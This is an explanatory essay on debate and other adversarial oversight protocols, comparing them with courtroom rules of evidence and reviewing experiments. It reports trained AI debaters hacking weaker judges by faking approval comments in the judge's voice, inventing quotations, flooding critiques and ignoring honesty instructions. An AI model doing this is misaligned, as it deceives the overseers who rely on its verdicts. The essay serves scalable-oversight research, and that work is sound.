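# Institutional rules against manipulation in adversarial AI protocols

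## Adversarial protocols and the case for rules above the contest

In an adversarial protocol, AI systems with opposed goals argue in front of a judge, and developers use the judge's verdict to train those systems or to check their answers. The best-known example is debate. Two AI systems, the debaters, defend opposite answers to a question, or one defends an answer and the other, a critic, attacks it. The judge then picks a winner. The judge can be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well.

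Debate is a method studied in scalable oversight, the field concerned with how to supervise AI systems on questions their human supervisors cannot answer. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, but they worry that the contest rewards whatever persuades the judge, including tactics that have nothing to do with being right. Courts have the same worry about lawyers, and many of the safeguards that researchers have proposed for debate have precedents in court, such as rules of evidence, cross-examination, juries, and appeals.

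### How one debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

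Their example is somebody asking where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to something the judge can assess, rather than listing every consideration for and against Alaska, and a debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through has lost. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move was good but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score at the end.

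In that version the debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one. Many later experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater has to defend the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions concerned science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge began by stating a probability for each of two answers. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were verbatim. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue.

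The scoring determines what each participant tries to do. If the judge finishes with probability *p* on the correct answer after choosing *t* times to continue, the judge scores log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. Each debater scores log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's side. So if the judge ends at 80% on the right answer after two continuations, the judge scores about −0.42, the honest debater −0.32, and the dishonest one −2.32. The judge does best on average by reporting an honest degree of belief, while the debaters do best by moving that belief toward their assigned sides.

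When the debaters are AI systems in training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model at Google DeepMind write solutions to mathematics problems while the same model also acted as their critic. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was *r*, the fraction of votes favouring its solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Because the reward is based on the judge's votes, with no check of whether the solution was correct, this kind of contest can teach manipulation.

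### Why anyone wants this, and the alternative with one expert

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences by having people rate its answers. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, Michael and colleagues point out, training on their ratings produces answers that merely sound truthful. Debate is supposed to help these raters by adding an opponent who knows as much as the speaker and has a reason to point out flaws. The approach depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support the claim with an argument from complexity theory, but say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

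Tests of debate usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opposing expert. A coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the expert tries to mislead the judge half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

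In the New York experiment, judges answered 84% of questions correctly after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Just over half of the mistakes in consultancy came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would probably do more often. In debate, 46% of the mistakes came from the honest debater missing something, and greater skill should make that rarer. This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from human debaters. When GPT-4 replaced them, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

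The comparison can also fairly be criticised because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the consultant instead argued for the answer it had produced, and the critic was free to agree. On programming and logic puzzles, debate still improved the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested. It made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it.

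The most recent human evidence points the same way, with a similar limitation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific developments before and after they read an exchange. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so although it gained sixteen points, it finished only about nine ahead. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

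An opponent often helps, but how much seems to depend heavily on who is judging and what the judge does with the arguments, and the debaters have no reason to fix either.

### The trial as a model

In an adversarial trial, each side has an advocate whose job is to win, and a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome decides. Both advocates work under rules that neither may change, about what counts as evidence, who speaks when, and what happens to a lawyer who cheats. In some other legal systems, the judge investigates instead. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists what people usually mean by a fair trial. Only one item on the list concerns the arguing itself, which is that both parties can speak and can contest the other's evidence. The others are an impartial judge, rules for disqualifying a judge who isn't impartial, and timely notice to the parties.

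The comparison appeals to people who work on debate because a supervisor may not be able to take AI systems at their word. When Bowman (2023) presented the New York results in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member asked why one would copy debate when scientists get at the truth through peer review, where nobody has to defend a position they disbelieve. Bowman answered that peer review works because we can mostly take people's word for what they believe. He would rather not assume that about AI systems, so the supervisor's situation is closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

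Irving and colleagues also thought legal argument a useful analogy, since experts in court explain things to jurors who know nothing of the field. But they noted a difference. In their game each debater picks its own side, so nobody has the job of fooling the judge. Experiments that assign sides remove that protection. One debater in each pair must defend the wrong answer, like a lawyer with a guilty client, and this strengthens the case for courtroom-style rules.

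### Moves, rules and enforcing bodies

Suppose a company has written a program that stores customers' files, and wants to know whether it is safe to release, meaning that no customer can get at another customer's files. The program is far too long for the engineer in charge to read, but two AI systems have read all of it. One, the defender, argues that the program is safe, and the other, the critic, argues that it isn't, with the engineer as judge.

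The critic says that an odd file name makes the program return somebody else's document. The defender replies that an earlier check rejects such names. The critic answers that the check runs when a customer uploads a file but not when they rename one. The engineer can now test this by uploading a file, renaming it, and seeing what comes back. Debate is working as intended here. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar on programming problems, where a good critic could give the judge a specific input on which the program failed.

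But the critic could also have listed forty trivial warnings in an alarming tone, and the defender could have cited a security audit that never took place. Either tactic might mislead a busy engineer. Explaining what would prevent them is easier if we distinguish three levels.

| Level | In a court | In the software dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Moves within the contest | A lawyer's question, an exhibit, a closing speech | The odd file name, the reply about the earlier check, the invented audit |
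| Rules about moves | No forged evidence, no perjury | Every alleged flaw must come with an input that anyone can run; a debater may cite only documents on file |
| Bodies that enforce the rules and review the judge | A judge with power to punish contempt, a bar association, a court of appeal | A screener that runs each input before the engineer reads about it; a second team that rechecks a sample of the engineer's verdicts |

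The lower two rows list institutional constraints, which are rules or bodies above the contest that govern which moves debaters may make, who decides, and who checks the decider. Even a very effective rebuttal is not an institutional constraint, because it depends on a debater choosing to make it and on the judge being able to follow it.

Rules about moves are already common in debate experiments, though researchers tend to describe them as setup details. One example is the New York study's rule on verbatim quotations. In the debates for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the prompt for each turn instructs the model to use only a fixed list of evidence and not to invent more.

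Such details can decide the result. In 2018 Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. An honest debater and a lying one then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest side won 74.4% of games when the liar could profit from any wrong guess by the judge, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. With four pixels, the same rule raised the honest side's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%. The two versions used the same pixels and the same judge, and differed only in whether a debater could change its story. This was a toy setting, in which the debaters were a search program with full access to the judge and could not lie about a pixel's colour.

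Kenton and colleagues ran into the same problem in training. In early runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and because the judge favored long critiques, the critic was soon winning on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. A 150-word limit, with a deduction from the reward for exceeding it, kept the game balanced. They now think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players. They acknowledge that the limit may not leave a critic enough room to make a sound but complicated objection.

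Enforcing bodies are harder to find in this work. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers did the enforcing. They noticed something had gone wrong, worked out which weakness of the judge the critic was exploiting, and wrote a new rule. They could also measure how often the judge was right, because their mathematics problems had known answers, which they kept out of the debate training. The software company has no answer key. If its engineer has a systematic blind spot, the verdicts alone will not reveal it, and someone with another way of checking has to look for it.

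### Jiang's essay on law and alignment

*Humanity's Thousand-Year Alignment Experiment* (Jiang, 2026) presents a general form of the argument that adversarial AI needs this upper layer. The essay treats the law as a very long attempt at what AI researchers call alignment, getting agents with their own goals to behave as others want. It discusses adversarial procedure only briefly, alongside Hammurabi, Gödel and the jury.

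Jiang thinks adversarial procedure is valuable because even an impartial judge has blind spots, and each side has a strong incentive to find the weak points in the other's account. But the procedure has serious drawbacks. It assumes that the two sides have roughly equal resources, it invites an arms race in legal tactics, and it lets a lawyer hide the facts through selective presentation and abuse of procedure without telling a lie. Jiang asks whether building adversarial contests into AI systems would train the same skill of misleading without lying, and how far that skill would go. In one version of the essay, Jiang explicitly concludes that an adversarial system needs "meta-level institutional constraints" to keep it from turning into pure manipulation.

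The version on Jiang's own site is more specific about what is missing. Lawyers may defend a client aggressively, but judges, bar associations and the fear of contempt of court keep them from forging evidence or committing perjury. Jiang says adversarial AI training has none of these safeguards.

Taken literally, the part about judges is wrong, since debate has a judge by definition. But the judge in a debate usually only says who won. A judge in court also throws out evidence, stops a line of questioning, and can punish a lawyer on the spot, and above that judge sit people who can reverse the decision. Read that way, Jiang's complaint fits the experiments above rather well. They have moves and they have some rules, and the enforcing is mostly a matter of researchers keeping an eye on things. (The deduction for overlong critiques is perhaps the nearest thing to contempt of court in them,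 and it covers word count.)

Jiang states the problem but does not design a remedy. He or she recommends monitoring, quick correction and "governance structures" for resolving conflicts of value, but does not specify which moves debaters should be barred from making, who would rule on a violation, or what the penalty would be. The essay reports no experiment. Jiang asks who the Supreme Court of the AI world would be, and says only that each party has its own answer.

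Jiang notes that tax lawyers who hunt for loopholes show legislators where the statute is weak, and so end up improving the law. Rules against manipulation might be maintained in a similar way. Something like this happened with the word limit, where the critic's success at exploiting the judge showed the researchers which rule they were missing. But Jiang also points out that the law can improve slowly because the damage people do in the meantime is limited, whereas AI systems may not leave that much time between finding a loophole and fully exploiting it.

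## What manipulation is and why contests can reward it

Manipulation in a debate means influencing the verdict through the judge's errors or limits instead of through reasons that bear on the question. In the dispute over the file-storage program, a critic might stop the release by giving the engineer a reason, such as telling them to rename a file and see what comes back. The critic might also stop it through manipulation, by sending forty trivial warnings in an alarming tone and relying on the engineer being too busy to sort them.

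Irving and colleagues had a similar distinction in mind when they hoped that debaters would win by "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship." The distinction is harder to apply than to state, partly because manipulation resembles several ordinary things.

A debater can persuade honestly by leading with its best point and wording it well. This is not manipulation as long as the point itself is what convinces the judge.

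Lying differs from manipulation because it depends on what the debater says and believes, rather than on what moves the judge. The two often overlap, since a lie like the invented security audit works only if the judge can't check it. But a debater can manipulate using only true statements, and a lie that the judge sees through has no influence. Most debate experiments also use "lying" loosely, for any defence of an answer that is wrong according to the answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater who believes the wrong answer isn't lying when it defends it.

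A debater's honest error can look very much like manipulation to the judge. Suppose a critic misreads a line of code and reports a flaw that isn't there, and the engineer acting as judge believes it. As with manipulation, the false claim succeeds partly because the engineer can't check it. But the critic made the claim because it misread the line, and it will withdraw the claim if it sees the line again, whereas a manipulator would have made the claim whatever the line said.

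This suggests testing whether, over many debates, a debater makes the move just as often when the facts don't support it. The test doesn't require knowing an AI system's intentions. A critic that writes long, damning critiques of right and wrong solutions alike fails it, even if the critic has no intentions. Training can easily produce such a habit without any planning by the system, because the algorithm reinforces whatever won. The result is judge hacking, which is learned behaviour that wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. It is a special case of reward hacking, in which a trained system raises its reward without doing the intended task any better.

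### Three hard cases

Suppose the critic tells the engineer a true story about a clinic that used similar software. A patient's psychiatric notes reached her employer, and she lost her job. The story is evidence that flaws like the one in dispute do real harm if the clinic's leak came through a similar renaming flaw, but it has no bearing on the program if the leak came from a stolen password.

The definition is harder to apply when the story is relevant but so frightening that the engineer gives it ten times the weight it deserves. Under the definition, the influence the story would also have had on a calm, well-informed engineer is persuasion, and the excess is manipulation. A debater can't always tell in advance how large the excess will be, but if it learns to choose stories because they have this excess influence, it is hacking the judge.

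Now suppose the defender has a sound proof that renaming is safe. It writes the proof in specialist notation that the engineer can't read, although two plain sentences would have done, and the engineer gives in because it looks expert. The verdict is right and so is the argument, yet this is manipulation, since the argument isn't what moved the engineer. One might reply that nobody came to harm. That is true of this one verdict, but if the verdict is also a training reward, it reinforces the notation, and the notation would have served a bad proof just as well. (It matters that the notation was needless. If a proof has no simple version, the engineer has hit a limit that the defender did nothing to exploit.)

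Omission is the hardest case. The engineer asks whether the program checks file names, and the defender truthfully answers that it checks every name at upload, but leaves out that nothing checks a name when the customer changes it later. The engineer thinks the answer is complete and stops asking. From a lone adviser, that would be manipulation, because it works only if the engineer doesn't know what else to ask. In a debate, though, each side presents its own case and leaves the rest to the opponent, and here the critic has read the same program. An engineer who understands this won't assume the defender has mentioned everything relevant. The omission becomes manipulation when the opponent has no way to supply the missing information, for instance because only the defender has seen a log of past failures. Courts address this problem with duties of disclosure.

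### The argument that contests degenerate

The case for expecting manipulation from debate training rests on four claims:

1. The debater's reward follows the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.
2. The judge makes some mistakes systematically.
3. Learning to exploit those mistakes can be easier than learning to find the truth.
4. The opponent cannot always repair the damage.

If all four hold, training will push debaters toward manipulation even though nobody wants it and no debater started out inclined to it. Each of the four is open to dispute.

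Without an answer key, there is little to base the reward on except the judge's verdict. One objection is that this need not matter if debaters choose their own sides, as they do in the original game. Irving and colleagues also proposed telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. This would make manipulation a losing strategy if the opponent caught it and the judge agreed that it was manipulation.

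Kenton and colleagues answer differently in a post accompanying their paper. After training, they keep the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who attacks the solution as hard as possible, and they accept that it may lie. They care only whether the solver ends up giving correct answers. This is reasonable for a developer who uses debate only for training. But the engineer with the storage program relies on the verdict itself, so manipulation by either side does direct damage.

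A judge's random mistakes are fairly harmless compared with its systematic ones. If a judge errs at random, no move makes an error more likely, so debaters can't learn to exploit its errors. Averaging several votes, as the DeepMind team did, also removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove a preference for long critiques, because that preference affects every vote.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for developers to find a better judge or correct each bias as they discover it. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something else in the training prevents this. This hypothesis held in every set-up they tried in which a solver trained against a judge without an opponent.

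Some direct evidence suggests that exploiting a judge can be easier to learn than mathematics. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth. Solvers trained against an answer key then did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised on. For solvers trained against the judge, the corresponding gap in reward grew only a little, because what they had learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new questions. The researchers suggest that a judge's weak spots may be the same on every question, while each question needs its own mathematics. They add that even a few problems where the judge can be exploited might therefore have an outsized effect.

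But telling the truth can also be the easier way to win. The same team told some solvers to give wrong answers on purpose. Training against the judge taught them to ignore the instruction, and their accuracy peaked at about the same level as for solvers with normal instructions. Solving the problem seems to have been the simplest way to win, at least early on. For solvers without an opponent, accuracy rose at first and then fell as they learned to hack the judge.

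### Are lies harder to defend than to refute?

The main reason to hope that an opponent can repair the damage is the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how this could work.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The true answer is 78,498, but one debater lies and claims 78,500. The judge has no time to count. The protocol requires the liar to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, and the liar's figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the liar has to split that half's count in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check, so the liar loses.

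The liar needed a new lie in every round, while the honest debater only had to point. The judge did some addition and tested a single number. Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what a judge limited to quick calculations can decide. Alone, such a judge can decide the class of problems called P. With one adviser who supplies checkable evidence, the judge can decide problems in the class NP. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly over enough turns, the judge can decide problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

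The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge that makes no mistake at the final step. Manipulation can succeed if either assumption fails. If the judge reliably misjudges some kinds of small question, a dishonest debater only has to steer the argument towards one of them. Imperfect debaters may also be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which is too tangled for the opponent or the judge to search with reasonable effort.

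Irving and colleagues were also worried that people might believe what they want to hear. If the liar opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the honest reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. They hoped this would stop mattering above some threshold of judging ability, but didn't know whether people are above it.

Even if lies are easy to refute, the honest side needs a chance to refute them. A critic can expose a solver who defends a wrong answer. But a critic can also lie about a correct answer, and if the critic speaks last, the solver can't respond. Carro and colleagues found a strong advantage for the second speaker in five of six pairings of models when debaters took turns and the second could read what the first had just written.

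Even when the opponent gets to reply, the reply helps only if it is better than what the judge would have worked out alone. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, how much better the critic was than the judge at recognising wrong answers predicted whether debate helped, but the judge's general ability did not.

### What happened when DeepMind trained debaters

In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested the whole argument with and without opponents. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The researchers kept the judge frozen, so it could not adapt as the debaters learned about it. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems, which resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The solver started slightly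 below that level and soon passed it.

The researchers compared three sources of reward for the solver, and used separate problems to measure how accurate it became:

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| A comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

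Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45% of it. The gain is small and comes from only eight runs (four with debate, three without an opponent, and one with known answers). The team calculated that debate's peak was almost certainly really higher, but they concede that the calculation overstates their confidence because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

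Without an opponent, the solver's accuracy declined after its peak while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

To measure how reliable the judge remained, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Suppose the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong ones and rejects *d*. The coefficient is

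(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)),

which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. It catches failures that a simple percentage hides. Take 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct. A judge that accepts 74 of the correct ones and 24 of the 25 wrong ones has given the right verdict 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time and scores 0.47. In the experiment the coefficient fell steadily when the solver had no opponent, and held steady for much longer when it did.

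The transcripts show that the solver trained without an opponent learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if somebody had already approved its work. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps, and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic took part, the solver didn't learn to impersonate others, but it still took shortcuts.

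The critic behaved less well. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or left unjustified, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. Its standard instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers instead instructed it to make the strongest case against the solution, it ended up behaving the same way, because the reward for winning outweighed its instructions.

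All of these results came from runs that limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, and they were similar at each limit. In early runs without a limit, the solver's accuracy collapsed, so the good result depends on this rule. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic grew more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held up.

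The rules mattered even more with a weaker judge. When the judge had no private reasoning and had to answer in under fifty words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. This often fooled the judge, even though it could read the solution. Giving the solver a turn to reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Although the replies were themselves full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, the judge seems to have done better hearing both sides than hearing only the critic.

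Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one that another team ran at about the same time. The other team used easier mathematics problems. The solver could do nearly all of them from the start, so the team handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to make spurious objections. The critic condemned correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the closing statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

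Answers can improve while the judge deteriorates because a solver in training learns from differences in reward between its attempts. Suppose the critic's tirades cut the chance of acceptance from 90% to 40% for correct solutions, and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct attempt still earns more on average than a wrong one, so the solver keeps learning to be correct. That stops once the critic can get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often, which may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

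Rising accuracy is therefore not evidence that the debate is honest or that the judge is sound. In this second experiment, the solver was worth keeping, but anyone who used the trained critic to help decide whether a solution was correct would have been worse off.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

The most encouraging evidence that it does comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of reading task as the New York study, with AI models as debaters. Each debater argued an assigned side in up to 150 words per round for three rounds, and software marked which quotations from the story were genuine. AI judges who couldn't see the story chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%.

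The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers rated the debaters using Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a player with a 100-point lead has a predicted 64% chance of winning. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

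In consultancy, the same selection had the opposite effect. Consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, and judges became less accurate. This contrast supports the original claim quite strongly, since adding an opponent was the only change, and with an opponent the pressure to persuade favoured the truth.

The setting favored honest debaters, though. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. Their models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty. And choosing the best of sixteen attempts is much weaker pressure than training, which can build habits the original model would almost never have shown.

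Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judges became more accurate. They expected better debaters to lead to better verdicts as long as skill at refuting grows along with skill at arguing. The DeepMind results give some reason to doubt that skill at refuting will always keep up. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when they used the answer key to train it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. They don't know why, but suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. In either case, an honest debater may know the truth and still be unable to convince the judge.

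Carro and colleagues studied sincerity rather than correctness. They asked four AI models 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed stable even when the question was reworded. They treated that answer as the model's belief. In debates judged by a weaker model, all four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

This fits the idea that lying is hard, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. When the judge heard the same question debated repeatedly, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so its opinions evidently strongly influenced its decisions. If it happened to share the debaters' opinions, that alone would make them seem more persuasive when sincere.

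In some rounds of the study, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, then let the model choose its side. The models frequently switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched without the description. And when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which were sincere, it tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. So even if sincerity helps a debater win, the advantage may not be apparent to a debater choosing a side or to a judge scoring arguments for quality.

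### Persuasion by volume

The training experiments all used AI judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to think that people are less easily swayed by a large volume of words. It reports on almost 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In most of the conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

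The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, an AI system increased charitable donations, relative to an unrelated chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

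Most of the advantage seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and the systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of claims that were false had practically no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. These results are correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they limited an AI system to human reply length and speed. It made only about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the elite debaters, who by then had had extra coaching.

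Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate, and an opposing AI system might have cancelled much of the effect. The questions also had no correct answer, and participants weren't trying to reach a verdict. (Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a judge has to decide straight away.) Still, the weakness looks much like the one DeepMind's critic exploited, and the same remedy, a length limit, removed the advantage, although it didn't help people notice which of the remaining dozen claims were false.

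## Admissibility rules: what debaters may put before the judge

A length limit controls how much a debater may say. Courts also control what kind of material reaches the people who decide, through admissibility rules that exclude certain material even when it is relevant.

In a US jury trial, the jury decides what happened, and the presiding judge decides what the jury may hear. A debate could divide the work the same way by adding a screener, a person or model that applies admissibility rules before the judge sees the arguments. A debate's judge picks the winner, so its closest counterpart in a jury trial is the jury, while the screener does the presiding judge's job.

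### Relevant evidence comes in by default

Federal courts in the United States share one code of evidence, the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which the House Judiciary Committee published in 2025 with amendments to December 2024. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise, and excludes irrelevant evidence.

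Rule 403 is the general exception. It lets a court exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to settle the question. The dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. The critic who sends the engineer forty trivial warnings about the file-storage program creates most of these dangers.

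A treatise section, *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, calls this the most important rule in evidence law, because in theory every item of evidence raises the problem. The court estimates the item's value, looks for the listed dangers, and then compares the two. The word "substantially" favours admission, so a close call goes to the side offering the evidence, as the drafting committee for Minnesota's version of the rule explained in a 1977 comment published by the Minnesota Legislature.

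The word "unfair" also matters because, according to teaching notes from Indiana University, evidence can be very emotional without being unfairly prejudicial if the emotion comes from the case itself. In the story of the clinic patient, alarm at the leak would be fair if a renaming flaw caused it, but if the cause was a stolen password, Rule 402 would exclude the story as irrelevant. Rule 403 is for relevant stories to which the engineer would give far too much weight.

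### When withholding evidence improves the verdict

A small calculation shows how a judge can do better with less of the relevant information. The odds are the probability that the program is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the program is unsafe divided by the probability of seeing it if the program is safe. The judge updates the odds by multiplying them by this ratio.

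The engineer starts with even odds, or 1. The test results and everything else in the debate have a combined ratio of 1/3, which favours the defender. The critic also has a vivid story about another product from the same supplier. The story deserves a ratio of 1.5, but the engineer finds it so disturbing that they give it 6. The engineer rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right.

| What the engineer does | Calculation | Odds that the program is unsafe | Verdict |
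|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the story its proper weight | 1 × 1/3 × 1.5 | 0.5 (33%) | Safe |
| Gives the story too much weight | 1 × 1/3 × 6 | 2 (67%) | Unsafe |
| Never hears the story | 1 × 1/3 | 1/3 (25%) | Safe |

Withholding the story loses information and leaves the engineer at 25% when the evidence supports 33%. But 25% is closer to 33% than 67% is, and the verdict is correct.

More generally, suppose an item deserves a ratio *t* above 1 and the judge would give it a larger ratio *m*. Admitting it makes the odds wrong by a factor of *m*/*t*, and excluding it makes them wrong by a factor of *t*. So exclusion leaves the judge closer to the correct odds whenever *m* is greater than *t*². For the story, the cut-off is 2.25. An item that deserves a ratio of 5 should be admitted unless the judge would give it more than 25. Rule 403 works roughly this way, because the more an item is worth,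 the more distortion a court must tolerate before excluding it.

An engineer can be closer to the correct odds and still reach the wrong verdict. If the other evidence had been less reassuring and left the odds at 0.8, the correct final odds would be 1.2, and the program should not be released. An engineer who overreacts to the story reaches 4.8 and correctly blocks the release, while one who never hears it stays at 0.8 and approves an unsafe program. With these ratios, excluding the story corrects the verdict when the other evidence leaves the odds between 1/6 and 2/3, but makes it wrong when they are between 2/3 and 1. A screener who rules early in the debate can't know which range the odds will fall in.

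### Character, hearsay and experts

Courts don't start this balancing from scratch for every item, because the rule's drafters had already done the weighing for some common kinds of evidence. In a note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 403* (2013), they describe the narrower rules that follow Rule 403 as concrete applications of the same balancing.

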